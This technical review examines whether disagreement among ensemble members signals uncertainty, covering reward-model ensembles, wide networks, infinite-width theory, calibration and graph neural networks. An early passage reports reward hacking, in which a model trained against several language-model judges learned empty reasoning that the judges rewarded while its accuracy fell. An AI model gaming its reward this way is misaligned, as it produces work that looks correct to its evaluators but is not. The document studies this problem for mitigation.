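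*Theoretical Limits of Language Model Alignment*, by Monteiro Paes and colleagues, gives a theoretical account of the same limit. If the members come from independent training runs, the policy trained on their mean score approaches the policy for the average reward model that such runs would produce. The gap between the two policies shrinks like 1/√M for M members, but any bias in that average remains however many members are added. The paper does not test ensembles experimentally.

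Pretraining introduces such biases. *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (Christian, Thompson and colleagues, 2026) describes two reward models that one developer trained on the same preference data. When scoring one-word answers about the greatest thing ever, the model based on Google's Gemma scored variants of "Love" highest, while the one based on Meta's Llama scored variants of "Freedom" highest. Christian and colleagues found matching differences in the pretrained models' word probabilities, and the pattern persisted when they trained new reward models under identical conditions. Ensemble members fine-tuned from a single base model would probably all inherit its bias.

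*RewardUQ* (2026) compared uncertainty estimates from ensembles of output layers, LoRA ensembles, dropout and a Bayesian output layer. No method was consistently best, and the size and prior training of the base model mattered most. Each estimate came from variations on one pretrained model, and the study did not test whether the estimates prevent reward hacking.

Using different base models is not enough either. In *Reinforcement Learning from Meta-Evaluation*, Rentschler and Roberts (2026) trained a model on mathematics problems using the average judgement of four language models from different families. Each judge estimated the probability that an answer was correct, without seeing the true answer. Accuracy rose at first, but late in training it fell while the reward kept rising, as it had with a single judge. The model had learned patterns of empty reasoning that most of the judges accepted.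 The researchers averaged log-probabilities without penalizing disagreement. A conservative rule might have delayed the collapse, but it could not have detected errors on which all the judges agreed.

Industrial systems face the same limit. *OneTrans-GSR* (2026), which ranks lists of items for users, trains its reward models on different parts of the data and subtracts a penalty when they disagree. According to the paper, this does not correct bias that the models share.

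Information from outside the ensemble can help when disagreement among its members cannot. When Rentschler and Roberts gave a single judge the correct answers for 1% of the training prompts, accuracy fell only slightly toward the end of training.

Dai, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Mitigating Reward Over-Optimization in RLHF via Behavior-Supported Regularization*, instead used the reward model's training data to identify unfamiliar responses. They trained a model to predict the next token in that data and called a response unsupported if it contained a token that this model ruled out. The reward model matched a larger model's preferences on 75.9% of pairs with supported responses and 58.1% of pairs with unsupported ones. Unsupported responses became more common as reinforcement learning continued. Their method penalizes these responses, so it can discourage one even when every reward model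 would give it a high score. In their experiments, it prevented overoptimization better than the methods they compared it with.

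## Wider networks whose predictions agree

Networks trained separately from random weights tend to disagree less as they get wider, much as the spread between separately trained language models falls with size. Unlike reward models fine-tuned from one pretrained model, these networks have no obvious reason to repeat each other's mistakes. Kirsch suggests that the drop in disagreement comes from averaging, which can remove disagreement even if every network lies in a different mode.

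### Averaging within groups

Suppose that someone trains S × M networks separately and divides them into S groups of M. Each group averages its members' predictions, as a deep ensemble does, so together the groups form an ensemble of ensembles. Let G be the group and J the network within it. By the chain rule for mutual information,

I(Y; G, J | x) = I(Y; G | x) + I(Y; J | G, x)

The left side is the disagreement among all the networks about the label Y. On the right are the disagreement between the group averages and the average disagreement inside a group. Writing the terms as entropies shows why they add up:

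H(overall average) − mean H(networks) = [H(overall average) − mean H(group averages)] + [mean H(group averages) − mean H(networks)]

As M grows with S fixed, each group average approaches the expected prediction over all random seeds, which is the same for every group. The difference between the entropy of the overall average and the mean entropy of the group averages, which is the mutual information that measures disagreement between groups, therefore goes to zero. The total disagreement does not vanish, because it is now inside the groups. The variance of a group average falls as 1/M, and mutual information is roughly proportional to variance when the differences are small, so the disagreement between groups should eventually fall at about the same rate.

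Four networks that give class A probabilities of 0.9, 0.9, 0.1 and 0.1 have a mutual information of 0.368 nats. There are three ways to divide them into two pairs.

| Pairs | Group averages | Between groups | Within groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 with 0.1, and 0.9 with 0.1 (two ways) | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.368 |
| 0.9 with 0.9, and 0.1 with 0.1 (one way) | 0.9 and 0.1 | 0.368 | 0 |

With random pairing, the expected disagreement between groups is 0.123 nats, a third of the total.

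Kirsch first demonstrated the effect on a one-dimensional regression problem with four training points. As the size of each of the ten groups rose from 1 to 64 networks, the groups' predictions came to agree even far from the training data. The effect also appeared in groups of random forests, so it does not depend on anything specific to neural networks.

The larger experiment used 24 residual networks trained on CIFAR-10. Kirsch regrouped the same networks in seven ways, from 24 groups of one to two groups of twelve, and computed the mutual information between groups on photographs of house numbers. This mutual information fell steadily towards zero as the groups grew. Some of the fall is arithmetic, because when networks are randomly divided into S groups of M, the expected share of the variance that lies between groups is (S − 1)/(SM − 1).

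| Groups × networks per group | 24 × 1 | 12 × 2 | 8 × 3 | 6 × 4 | 4 × 6 | 3 × 8 | 2 × 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected share of variance between groups | 100% | 48% | 30% | 22% | 13% | 9% | 4% |

Going from 24 groups of one network (24 × 1) to two groups of twelve (2 × 12) reduces the variance between groups 23-fold. Averaging the twelve networks in each group accounts for a factor of 12, and the rest comes from having only two groups to compare.

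The AUROC for detecting house numbers from this mutual information also declined, but slowly, and stayed at roughly 0.97 or above. Kirsch points out that a drop of this size can still decide whether a method beats simple confidence scores. Regrouping does not change the overall average, so accuracy, calibration and total entropy are the same for all seven arrangements. In this case, it is better to compute disagreement from the 24 individual networks.

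Part of the collapse is justified, because an average of twelve networks depends less on the random seed than one network does. But averaging does not shrink errors common to all the networks, so they make up a growing share of each group's error as M, the number of networks in the group, increases.

### Whether a wide network averages internally

Each unit in a layer receives a weighted sum over the units in the previous layer, so in a wide network each sum has many terms. Kirsch hypothesizes that this summing works like averaging over an ensemble. If so, an ensemble of wide networks would behave like an ensemble of ensembles, except that the user could not see the individual members of each inner ensemble.

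To test this, Kirsch trained ensembles of ten small networks on handwritten digits (MNIST). Each network had two hidden layers, which he widened by factors of up to 128. The table shows average mutual information on ordinary digits, on a set that includes ambiguous digits, and on pictures of clothing, the unfamiliar inputs. The bottom row is for an ensemble extracted from a single network.

| Ensemble of ten | Accuracy | Ordinary digits | Ambiguous digits | Clothing | AUROC, clothing |
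|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Width × 1 | 97.97% | 0.040 | 0.183 | 0.228 | 0.824 |
| Width × 4 | 98.59% | 0.023 | 0.149 | 0.192 | 0.840 |
| Width × 8 | 98.53% | 0.018 | 0.125 | 0.162 | 0.842 |
| Width × 32 | 98.66% | 0.011 | 0.084 | 0.110 | 0.847 |
| Width × 128 | 98.50% | 0.010 | 0.081 | 0.110 | 0.848 |
| Extracted from one network of width × 64 | 98.19% | 0.015 | 0.077 | 0.086 | 0.827 |

The widest networks disagreed about clothing half as much as the narrowest ones did, although the extra width gave them no information about clothing. Detection still improved slightly. Average disagreement about ordinary digits fell even faster, so the ratio of clothing disagreement to digit disagreement rose from about 6 to 11. However, a user who kept an alarm threshold chosen for the narrow networks would miss more of the clothing than before.

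Less disagreement would do no harm if each network's own predictions reflected uncertainty better. In an early note signed Andreas (2021), Kirsch asked what would happen if every member learned to give unfamiliar inputs nearly equal probabilities for all classes. Mutual information would then be close to zero, but total entropy would be near its maximum and could still be used to detect those inputs. That does not seem to have happened with the wider digit classifiers, because the gap in average total entropy between clothing and digits also shrank, from 0.48 to 0.28.

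If the units in a layer acted like independent networks, making the layers 32 times wider should cut the disagreement by a factor of about 32. On the clothing data, it fell by a factor of two and then levelled off. Any averaging within a network must therefore reduce disagreement much less than averaging separate networks does. This is plausible because the parts of one network train together and probably make correlated errors.

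Kirsch also tried to recover the hidden ensemble by learning ten masks for one network of width × 64. Each mask kept some rows and columns of every weight matrix and removed the others. Training rewarded masks that differed from one another and still classified the digits correctly. The ten resulting sub-networks were almost as accurate as full networks, which Kirsch takes as support for the hypothesis.

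The results are mixed. The sub-networks disagreed more than ten separate networks of width × 64 about ordinary digits (0.015 against 0.010) but less about clothing (0.086 against 0.114). Both differences make it harder to tell clothing from digits by disagreement. The sub-networks' AUROC from mutual information was lower than that of every ensemble of full networks in the table except the narrowest. Their total entropy also gave a slightly lower AUROC than the entropy of the single unmasked network (0.838 against 0.843). Choosing masks is also a form of training, so it can create sub-networks that disagree even if the original network was not averaging over anything like them. Kirsch accepts that other explanations are possible.

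### Large networks trained on little data

Kirsch's digit experiment repeated an earlier one by Fellaji and Pennerath (2024), in *The Epistemic Uncertainty Hole*. They expected epistemic uncertainty to fall with more training data and to rise with the number of parameters, because a larger network can fit the same data in more ways.

One study varied the width of the hidden layers and the size of the training set together, using ensembles of ten networks, each with two hidden layers. It also tested dropout, drawing 30 predictions from each network. On digits, mutual information fell with more data, as expected, but also with more parameters.

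On CIFAR-10, uncertainty dropped for large networks trained on few images, where it should have been highest. This drop is the "hole" in the paper's title. The effect also appeared in an ensemble of ten 18-layer residual networks, a more familiar kind of image classifier. The ensemble's average mutual information on test images rose with the size of the training set up to about a thousand images before falling.

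Detection of house numbers failed both for large networks trained on little data and for small networks trained on a lot. In both cases, the networks disagreed less about house numbers than about the CIFAR-10 test images, and the AUROC was below 0.5, which is worse than random guessing. Fellaji and Pennerath did not find the reason for the failure in small networks. Large networks trained on plenty of data detected house numbers well, so width alone does not cause detection to fail.

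The length of training may explain part of the hole. Fellaji and Pennerath trained on CIFAR-10 for 200 epochs whatever the size of the training set. If the batch size was also fixed, a network trained on a hundredth of the images received a hundredth of the updates. Networks trained so little may agree because they have learned little and all give nearly equal probabilities to every class. Larger networks were somewhat more accurate than smaller ones on the same data, which counts against this explanation but does not rule it out. Measuring the members' average entropy separately from their disagreement in each region would help test it, and Fellaji and Pennerath also call for such an analysis.

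### What infinite-width theory predicts

Kirsch also speculates that the hypothesis is linked to infinite-width theory, interpreting the theory to mean that every random initialization leads to the same predictor. The standard analysis contradicts this interpretation.

Lee, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Wide Neural Networks of Any Depth Evolve as Linear Models Under Gradient Descent*, studied networks trained on squared error with a small learning rate. As width increases, each weight needs to move less, and the network comes to behave as if it were linear in its weights:

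f(x) ≈ f₀(x) + ∇f₀(x) · (θ − θ₀)

Here θ₀ is the random starting point, f₀ is the function that the network computes there, and ∇f₀ is its gradient with respect to the weights. The solution depends on the tangent kernel, Θ(x, x′) = ∇f₀(x) · ∇f₀(x′), which measures how much a training step on input x′ changes the prediction for x. If X contains the training inputs and Y their targets, training to convergence gives

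f(x) = Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ Y + [f₀(x) − Θ(x, X) Θ(X, X)⁻¹ f₀(X)]

At infinite width the kernel is the same for every random start, so all the networks share the first term. The term in brackets contains f₀, which differs from network to network. The bracketed term is zero at the training inputs, where every network fits the targets, but is generally nonzero elsewhere.

A single training point x₁ with target y₁ makes this concrete. Let a = Θ(x, x₁)/Θ(x₁, x₁). Then

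f(x) = a y₁ + f₀(x) − a f₀(x₁)

If the initial outputs at x and x₁ each have variance 1 and their correlation is c, the variance across networks after training is 1 + a² − 2ac.

| Input x | a | c | Variance across trained networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| The training point itself | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Somewhat similar | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated | 0 | 0 | 1 |

Disagreement among infinitely wide networks can grow as inputs become less familiar, as an uncertainty estimate should. Lee and colleagues checked the formula on 100 networks with three hidden layers of 8,192 units, trained on 128 examples. For inputs between two training points, the mean and variance of the networks' predictions closely matched the formula throughout training.

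The simplest further assumption that makes the networks' predictions identical is that f₀ is zero everywhere, for example because the practitioner subtracts each network's initial output from its later ones. The bracketed term is then zero. At a finite width n, the kernel still varies between random initializations by an amount of order 1/√n, so the variance between the trained networks' predictions should shrink roughly as 1/n.

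Disagreement among the digit classifiers stopped falling at widths beyond × 32. Correlated units or a random initial function that survives training could explain this equally well. It is weak evidence for either, because the exact formula holds for squared error and those networks were classifiers.

The analysis is also relevant to whether a deep ensemble samples from the posterior. Lee and colleagues found that infinitely wide networks are samples from an exact Bayesian posterior if only the last layer trains, but that when all the layers train, the networks' distribution does not generally correspond to any posterior, however many networks there are.

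### One larger network instead of an ensemble

How much a user loses when disagreement shrinks depends on how much it was contributing. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Ensembles Work, But Are They Necessary?*, argue that it contributes little that a larger single network could not provide. They measure the uncertainty of a prediction p by U(p) = 1 − Σ p², which splits much as entropy does:

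U(averaged prediction) = variance across members + average U of the members

Abe and colleagues trained five copies of each of ten architectures on CIFAR-10 and tested ensembles of them on shifted images: newly collected test photographs, ImageNet photographs of the same classes, and artificially corrupted images. They did the same with three architectures on ImageNet. As in earlier work, members disagreed more on the shifted images. But among images on which the members had the same average uncertainty, the variance of their predictions was almost the same for ordinary and shifted images, differing by about 1% in the main examples. The difference was larger for some networks and some artificial corruptions, but not in a consistent pattern.

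Exact Bayesian inference can behave differently. Abe and colleagues fitted a Gaussian process, whose posterior has an exact formula, to 25 points on a line. The posterior variance was much higher outside the range of the data, even at the same level of noise. They conclude that deep ensemble members should not be treated as true posterior samples, and that users should be careful about interpreting disagreement as epistemic uncertainty.

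They then compared an ensemble of four 18-layer residual networks with one wider network of similar accuracy. The Brier score is the squared distance between the predicted probabilities and the correct answer, so lower is better.

| Test images | Accuracy, ensemble of four | Accuracy, one wider network | Brier score, both | Correlation of improvements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 94.3% | 94.3% | 0.084 | 0.81 |
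| Newly collected test images | 86.1% | 86.3% | 0.210 | 0.76 |

The last column compares, image by image, how much ensembling and widening each improved on a single small network. The two mostly helped on the same images. The expected gain in Brier score from ensembling is exactly the variance across members, so in effect the small networks disagreed about the images that a larger network would handle better.

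A third test was whether ensembles perform better under shift than their accuracy on ordinary images would predict. Across hundreds of single networks and ensembles, performance on ordinary images largely predicted performance on shifted ones, and ensembles followed the same trend as single networks. This was true of accuracy, negative log-likelihood, the Brier score and a squared version of calibration error. ECE, however, showed no clear trend, and on the newly collected CIFAR-10 test images ensembles had somewhat better ECE than expected from the single networks. Ensembles that mixed architectures did no better than the others.

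The evidence is strong for the kind of shift the researchers studied, but all their shifted images belonged to classes the networks had learned. A photograph of a house number has no correct answer among the CIFAR-10 classes, and the researchers did not test whether disagreement helps to flag one. Zamyatin and colleagues found that a deep ensemble detected house numbers better than one network of the same size, but they did not compare it with a larger network, so their result does not answer the question either.

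Evidence from language models points partly the other way. In the largest public models that Ravanbakhsh and colleagues examined, disagreement within an ensemble predicted error better than a single model's entropy, even though one larger model usually had a lower loss than an ensemble. An ensemble can therefore predict less well for the compute it uses and still provide information about its own errors.

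Abe and colleagues accept that ensembling has a practical advantage. It improves almost any network without further design work, whereas training a single network to match an ensemble is not always straightforward. They claim that a single network can achieve the same kind of improvement.

### Rewarding disagreement

Rewarding disagreement did little to improve pairs of small language models. Abe, Buchanan and colleagues (2023), in *Pathologies of Predictive Diversity in Deep Ensembles*, tested the idea on 574 ensembles of image classifiers. One of their four methods trained the members together to minimize

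average member loss + γ × spread

A negative γ rewards disagreement, a positive γ discourages it, and γ = 0 is ordinary training. The other three methods used different measures of disagreement. Most ensembles had four members.

| Intervention | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Rewarding disagreement | Better in 73% of 86 ensembles | Worse in 61% of 134, no significant change in 29% |
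| Discouraging disagreement | Worse in 56% of 82 ensembles, unchanged in 40% | Similar or better in 74% of 149 |

On ImageNet, three 18-layer networks reached 71.5% accuracy with ordinary training. Encouraging disagreement between them lowered accuracy to 71.1% with γ = −0.5 and 70.2% with γ = −0.9, while slightly discouraging it, with γ = 0.1, gave 71.4%. Negative log-likelihood and ECE followed the same pattern.

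Abe and colleagues attribute the difference to how often the networks are already right. Suppose that four members all give the correct class a probability of 0.99. They can disagree noticeably only if at least one of these probabilities falls. If one drops to 0.6, the average falls to about 0.89 and the ensemble's loss rises from 0.010 to 0.114. Large classifiers are confident and correct on most images, so increasing disagreement can worsen many predictions and improve few. The training method cannot identify wrong predictions in advance, and an ordinary ensemble correctly classified most of the images on which the method increased disagreement.

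If this explanation is right, regression should be different, because one member's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. The researchers found that large regression ensembles could benefit from a reward for disagreement. However, they also cite concurrent work by Jeffares and colleagues in which one of the same training methods led to degenerate solutions even in regression and with small networks.

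Disagreement is less of a problem when accuracy doesn't fall. Abe and colleagues built more than a thousand ensembles from existing networks and found that, when the members were equally good, mixing architectures gave slightly better results than using a single architecture. Choosing better members helped far more, even though the best networks made very similar predictions.

These results concern the quality of the averaged prediction on familiar or moderately shifted images. They do not show that the remaining disagreement is a good warning signal for inputs from unfamiliar classes. The study did not include methods that make members differ in their weights or features instead of their predictions.

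### What temperature scaling can repair

An ensemble that has lost its diversity is often overconfident, because averaging no longer tempers the members' confidence. Guo and colleagues recommend a simple correction for overconfident classifiers called temperature scaling. If a network gives class i a raw score zᵢ, the corrected probability is

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ/T) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ/T)

A temperature T above 1 moves the probabilities closer together. The user chooses the value that minimizes negative log-likelihood on held-out examples, which means fitting one number without retraining. For a collapsed ensemble, this can make average confidence match accuracy, and the ECE on familiar data may become as low as that of a diverse ensemble.

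The same correction applies to every input. Suppose a collapsed ensemble with two classes scores the predicted class 3 points above the other on all of 1,000 familiar inputs and 200 inputs from neither class.

| Inputs | Share correct | Confidence at T = 1 | T = 2 | T = 3.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 familiar | 82% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| 200 unfamiliar | 0% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 |
| All 1,200 | 68% | 0.95 | 0.82 | 0.68 |

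Fitting T on familiar data gives T = 2, which makes the confidence exactly right for familiar inputs but far too high for unfamiliar ones. Fitting T on the mixture gives T = 3.9 and an ECE near zero, but the confidence is too low for familiar inputs and still much too high for unfamiliar ones. The average score can therefore be good even when the confidence completely fails to separate the two groups.

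With two classes, changing the temperature T never alters which of two predictions is more confident, so the AUROC of a single network's confidence stays the same. With more classes, the order can change somewhat, but T still carries no information about whether a particular input resembles the training data. Temperature scaling also cannot restore disagreement, because members with identical scores still have identical probabilities after the correction, and their mutual information remains zero.

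Now suppose the ensemble has two members that still differ on unfamiliar inputs, where one favors the first class and the other favors the second, each by 3 points. Their averaged prediction is 0.5 at any temperature, while confidence on the familiar inputs is 0.82 at T = 2. The unfamiliar inputs are therefore still easy to pick out after the same correction.

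## Graph neural networks that agree after independent training

Separately trained image classifiers disagree less as they get wider, but large ones trained on plenty of data still disagree enough to flag unfamiliar images. Graph neural networks make predictions from graphs, in which edges connect nodes such as traffic sensors, scientific papers or atoms. These networks seem to lose much of their disagreement even at ordinary widths. The main evidence comes from Vieira and colleagues, who trained standard deep ensembles on eight graph datasets.

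Most graph neural networks use message passing, a framework into which Gilmer, Schoenholz and colleagues (2017), in *Neural Message Passing for Quantum Chemistry*, fitted several earlier models. Each node i holds a list of numbers hᵢ, which starts as the node's input features. In every layer, the node collects a message from each neighbour, adds the messages up (or combines them in some other way that ignores their order), and updates its own numbers:

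new hᵢ = γ(hᵢ, Σ ψ(hᵢ, hⱼ)), summing over the neighbours j of node i

The functions γ and ψ contain the trained weights and are the same at every node. After three layers, a node's numbers depend on everything within three edges of it. In a graph convolutional network (GCN), one of the simplest versions, each node roughly averages its neighbours' numbers with its own, so connected nodes tend to get similar predictions. This suits graphs with homophily, which *Graph Posterior Network* (Stadler, Charpentier and colleagues, 2021) describes as the tendency of similar nodes to connect. Heterophily is the opposite tendency.

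Researchers often assumed that deep ensembles would work as well on graphs as on images. In *Accurate and Scalable Estimation of Epistemic Uncertainty for Graph Neural Networks*, Trivedi, Heimann and colleagues (2024) wrote that Bayesian methods often struggle to outperform deep ensembles, which they said sample different functional modes. Vieira and colleagues tested whether the ensemble members compute different functions.

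### Traffic speeds in San Jose

The first test was PEMS, a road-network task from *Matérn Gaussian Processes on Graphs* (Borovitskiy, Mostowsky and colleagues, 2020). Its graph represents the highways of San Jose, California, with 1,016 nodes. Sensors at 325 of the nodes recorded traffic speeds at 5:30 on a Monday afternoon. In the original setup, a model learns from 250 sensors and predicts the speeds at the other 75.

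The nodes have no informative features, so Vieira and colleagues gave the networks the training speeds as inputs. Each network predicted a mean and a variance for every node. The table compares ordinary GCNs with three alternatives. The constant prediction uses the same Gaussian, fitted to the training speeds, for every node. The Bayesian GCN samples its weights from a distribution fitted by variational inference. The Gaussian process has no neural network and treats the speeds at all nodes as jointly Gaussian, with correlations that depend on how the roads connect.

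| Method | NLL | Root mean squared error (mph) |
|---|---|---|
| Constant prediction | 1.37 | 16.4 |
| One GCN | 2.51 | 13.5 |
| Deep ensemble of five GCNs | 2.39 | 13.6 |
| Bayesian GCN | 1.32 | 13.4 |
| Gaussian process | 0.98 | 11.1 |

The ensemble predicted speeds better than the constant did, but its NLL was about 1 nat worse because its predicted variances were far too small. As a rough illustration, suppose speeds are scaled by their standard deviation of about 17 mph and a forecaster's typical error is 13.6 mph. Always predicting a standard deviation of 6 mph gives an NLL of about 2.4, while predicting one of 13.6 mph gives about 1.2.

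Disagreement among the members could have corrected this, because an ensemble adds the variance of its members' means to the average of their predicted variances. By the same calculation, the correction would have required the members' predictions to vary with a standard deviation of about 12 mph. They evidently varied much less, because the ensemble's error was no lower than a single network's, and that much variation would have made it clearly lower. The ensemble's uncertainty was low across the map and sometimes spiked at the training sensors, where it should have been lowest.

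The Gaussian process gave higher uncertainty far from the sensors, which seems sensible, but distance may not be the only factor. Lau, Knoblauch and Sharrock (2026), in *Predictively Oriented Gaussian Process Posteriors*, compared a standard Gaussian process on this data with one fitted directly for the quality of its predictive distribution. With 250 training sensors, the NLL was 1.12 for the standard version and 0.93 for the new one. Their mean speeds were almost the same, but the new version predicted much more variability on some roads, even near sensors. These scores are not directly comparable with those in the table because the data splits differ, but both are far better than the ensemble's 2.39.

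### Small gains on seven other datasets

PEMS is an unusual task for a graph neural network because its nodes have no useful features. On the other seven datasets, the ensembles clearly beat a constant prediction but improved little on a single network. In the table, Cora, CiteSeer, Tolokers2 and MolHIV are classification tasks, and the rest are regression. The likelihood gain is exp(NLL of one network − NLL of the ensemble) − 1, the typical relative increase in the probability given to the true answer. It uses rounded averages, so it differs slightly from the paper's figures.

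| Dataset | NLL, one network | NLL, ensemble of five | Likelihood gain | ECE, one network | ECE, ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cora (citations) | 0.612 | 0.600 | 1.2% | 0.123 | 0.122 |
| CiteSeer (citations) | 0.929 | 0.929 | 0.0% | 0.142 | 0.141 |
| Tolokers2 | 0.371 | 0.367 | 0.4% | 0.079 | 0.077 |
| MolHIV (molecules) | 0.115 | 0.112 | 0.3% | 0.057 | 0.054 |
| Artnetviews | 0.993 | 0.958 | 3.6% | 0.033 | 0.009 |
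| Chameleon | 0.868 | 0.749 | 12.6% | 0.137 | 0.266 |
| QM9 (molecules, 5% of the data) | 0.833 | 0.803 | 3.0% | 0.568 | 0.595 |

Vieira and colleagues summarize the gains as below 1% for the main classification tasks and typically about 5% for regression. Reference studies, mostly of computer vision, report roughly 20% for both. Chameleon had the largest gain, roughly 14% by the paper's own calculation, but it varied a lot between runs.

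No method could reach the 20% benchmark on MolHIV. A single network already has an NLL of 0.115 there, so even a perfect classifier, with an NLL of zero, would raise the likelihood by only about 12%. CiteSeer is stronger evidence because a perfect classifier would raise the likelihood by about 150%, yet five networks together gained nothing measurable.

Ensembles of ten gave almost the same results as ensembles of five. The researchers also tested a distribution shift on Tolokers2 and Artnetviews by training on nodes whose neighbours are seldom connected to one another and testing on nodes whose neighbours often are. Predictions became much worse, and on Artnetviews the share of variance that the ensemble explained fell from 0.60 to 0.36. The members should have disagreed more on these unfamiliar nodes, which would have made the ensemble more useful, but its likelihood gain stayed below 1%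 on Tolokers2 and below 3% on Artnetviews.

The epistemic part of the uncertainty was small everywhere. In classification, mutual information rarely exceeded a tenth of its maximum possible value. In regression, the variance between members was well below the average variance they predicted. Vieira and colleagues contrast this with a 2017 vision study by Kendall and Gal in which the epistemic part was about five times the aleatoric part. That study used dropout instead of separately trained networks, so the results are only loosely comparable. A low ratio could also be correct if most of the remaining error is noise. The results under shift and on PEMS are more informative, because the members' predictions agreed there despite large errors.

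### Swapping means and variances

A lower NLL can come from a more accurate mean or from a better variance. To separate the two in regression, Vieira and colleagues kept the ensemble's mean and changed its variance:

| Version | Mean | Variance |
|---|---|---|
| Full ensemble | Average of the members' means | Average of the members' variances, plus the variance of their means |
| Without disagreement | Average of the members' means | Average of the members' variances |
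| One member's variance | Average of the members' means | Variance stated by one randomly chosen member |

On Artnetviews and QM9, all three versions had nearly the same NLL, which was lower than a single network's. Replacing the ensemble's variance with that of one random member made almost no difference, so the improvement came from the mean. The three NLLs differed more on Chameleon.

The members did disagree somewhat, since their mean was more accurate than they were individually. The reported errors imply that the variance between members was about 5% of their squared error on Artnetviews, 11% on QM9 and 13% on Chameleon. Disagreement this small lowers the NLL much more by making the mean more accurate than by adding to the stated variance. Removing a small fraction d of the squared error lowers the NLL of a well-calibrated Gaussian by about d/2, whereas leaving the same fraction out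 of the stated variance raises it by only about d²/4. For d = 0.05, these changes are 0.025 and 0.0006 nats. The full ensemble could still have performed better if the members had disagreed most on the inputs with the largest errors, but on Artnetviews and QM9 they evidently did not.

In classification, the mean and the variance cannot be swapped, because one set of probabilities expresses both the answer and the confidence. The researchers instead measured the arithmetic spread, which is the amount that pooling lowered the NLL. It was close to zero on every classification dataset they tested, and the best single networks sometimes matched the whole ensemble. They suggest that training several networks and running only the one that does best on validation data might retain most of the benefit.

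### Better NLL with worse calibration

On Chameleon, ensembling improved the NLL from 0.868 to 0.749 but nearly doubled the ECE, from 0.137 to 0.266. In regression, the ECE compares how often the true values fall inside the predicted intervals with how often they should. For example, about 68% of true values should fall within one predicted standard deviation of the predicted mean.

The swap test suggests how the two scores can move in opposite directions. For example, if a network predicts a standard deviation of 1 but its errors have a standard deviation of only 0.8, averaging several such networks could reduce the standard deviation of the errors to 0.6 while leaving the predicted value at 1.

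| Prediction | Standard deviation of errors | Stated standard deviation | NLL | True values within one stated standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One network | 0.8 | 1 | 1.24 | 79% |
| Ensemble | 0.6 | 1 | 1.10 | 90% |
| Ensemble with corrected variance | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.91 | 68% |

The ensemble has a better NLL because its mean is closer to the truth, but its intervals, which were already too wide, are now even wider relative to its errors. Adding the variance between members would widen them further. This would explain the Chameleon result if the single networks were already underconfident. If they were overconfident, as on PEMS, a more accurate mean would improve both scores.

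Image classifiers can show the same effect, as LoRA-Ensemble did on CIFAR-100. *Uncertainty Quantification and Deep Ensembles* (Rahaman and Thiery, 2020) and *Should Ensemble Members Be Calibrated?* (2021) both recommend pooling the predictions before fitting any correction. But such a correction, like temperature scaling, would not identify which nodes need wider intervals.

### Different weights, similar functions

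Members that make nearly the same predictions might also have nearly the same weights. Vieira and colleagues checked this by averaging the members' weights into one network. If the members lay in one bowl-shaped basin, the average should have been closer to the bottom and at least as good as a typical member.

Averaging the members' weights generally produced a much worse network. In regression, the averaged network predicted about as poorly as a constant. In classification, even the best averaged network was less accurate than the worst individual one. The NLL improved only on QM9, where the averaged network gave nearly the same uncertainty for every molecule. The members therefore had substantially different weights but similar predictions, which is functional collapse. The result does not support the idea that the members share a single basin.

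The failed average does not show that the members lie in separate basins either, because permutation symmetry alone can make the average of two equivalent networks useless. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically require shared early training or aligned neurons. *Unveiling Mode Connectivity in Graph Neural Networks* (Li, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) examined pairs of graph networks on 12 graphs. Loss often rose along the straight line between two networks, but a simple curve of low loss usually connected them. On Cora and CiteSeer, loss rose only slightly even along the straight line, which is hard to reconcile with the poor performance of the averaged networks in the later study. Averaging five networks instead of two, or training them differently, may explain the discrepancy.

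### A bound from smoothness

Vieira and colleagues offer a partial explanation for why ensemble members agree on predictions at individual nodes. Every member fits the known labels, so the members agree at training nodes. If predictions also change little from one node to the next, they can't diverge much between training nodes.

The theorem measures smoothness by the Dirichlet energy. For a graph with one prediction zᵢ at each node,

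energy = Σ (zᵢ − zⱼ)², summing over all edges between nodes i and j

The energy is zero when all connected nodes have the same prediction. The theorem assumes that the average energy of a trained network's predictions is limited, that the networks fit the training labels to within a small average squared error, and that every connected part of the graph contains a training node. It concludes that the members can disagree substantially only if they have energy to spare beyond what fitting the labels requires, if some nodes are poorly connected to the training nodes, or if the fit is loose. When the fit is exact, the bound is

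V_epi ≤ (ρ − E_min)/λ_U

- V_epi is the variance of the prediction across training runs, added up over all nodes.
- ρ is the upper limit on the average energy of a trained network's predictions.
- E_min is the lowest energy that any set of predictions can have while matching the training labels.
- U is the set of nodes without training labels, and λ_U measures how firmly the training nodes hold the predictions at U in place. To find it, take the graph Laplacian (a matrix with each node's number of neighbours on the diagonal and −1 for each edge), delete the rows and columns of the training nodes, and compute the smallest eigenvalue.

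The proof splits the average energy of the members into the energy of their mean plus the average energy of their deviations from it. The mean also matches the labels, so its energy is at least E_min, which leaves at most ρ − E_min for the average energy of the deviations. Because the deviations are zero at the training nodes, their sum of squares is at most their energy divided by λ_U.

Suppose the end nodes of a four-node path have training labels 0 and 3. The smoothest fit is 0, 1, 2, 3, so E_min = 1 + 1 + 1 = 3. Deleting the end nodes' rows and columns from the graph Laplacian leaves a matrix with 2 on the diagonal and −1 elsewhere. Its eigenvalues are 1 and 3, so λ_U = 1. The table shows three ensembles, each with two equally likely members, and ρ is set to the members' average energy.

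| First member | Second member | ρ | V_epi | Bound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
| 0, 1.5, 2.5, 3 | 0, 0.5, 1.5, 3 | 3.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 0, 1.5, 1.5, 3 | 0, 0.5, 2.5, 3 | 4.5 | 0.5 | 1.5 |

The last two ensembles disagree by the same amount, but the last one requires three times as much spare energy because its deviations change sign between neighbours. The same spare energy also allows more disagreement when unlabelled nodes are farther from the labels. With nine unlabelled nodes between the ends instead of two, λ_U falls to about 0.098, and spare energy of 0.5 allows an average variance of up to 0.57 per unlabelled node, compared with 0.25 on the short path. None of these quantities depends on the true values at the unlabelled nodes, so the members can agree closely on wrong predictions.

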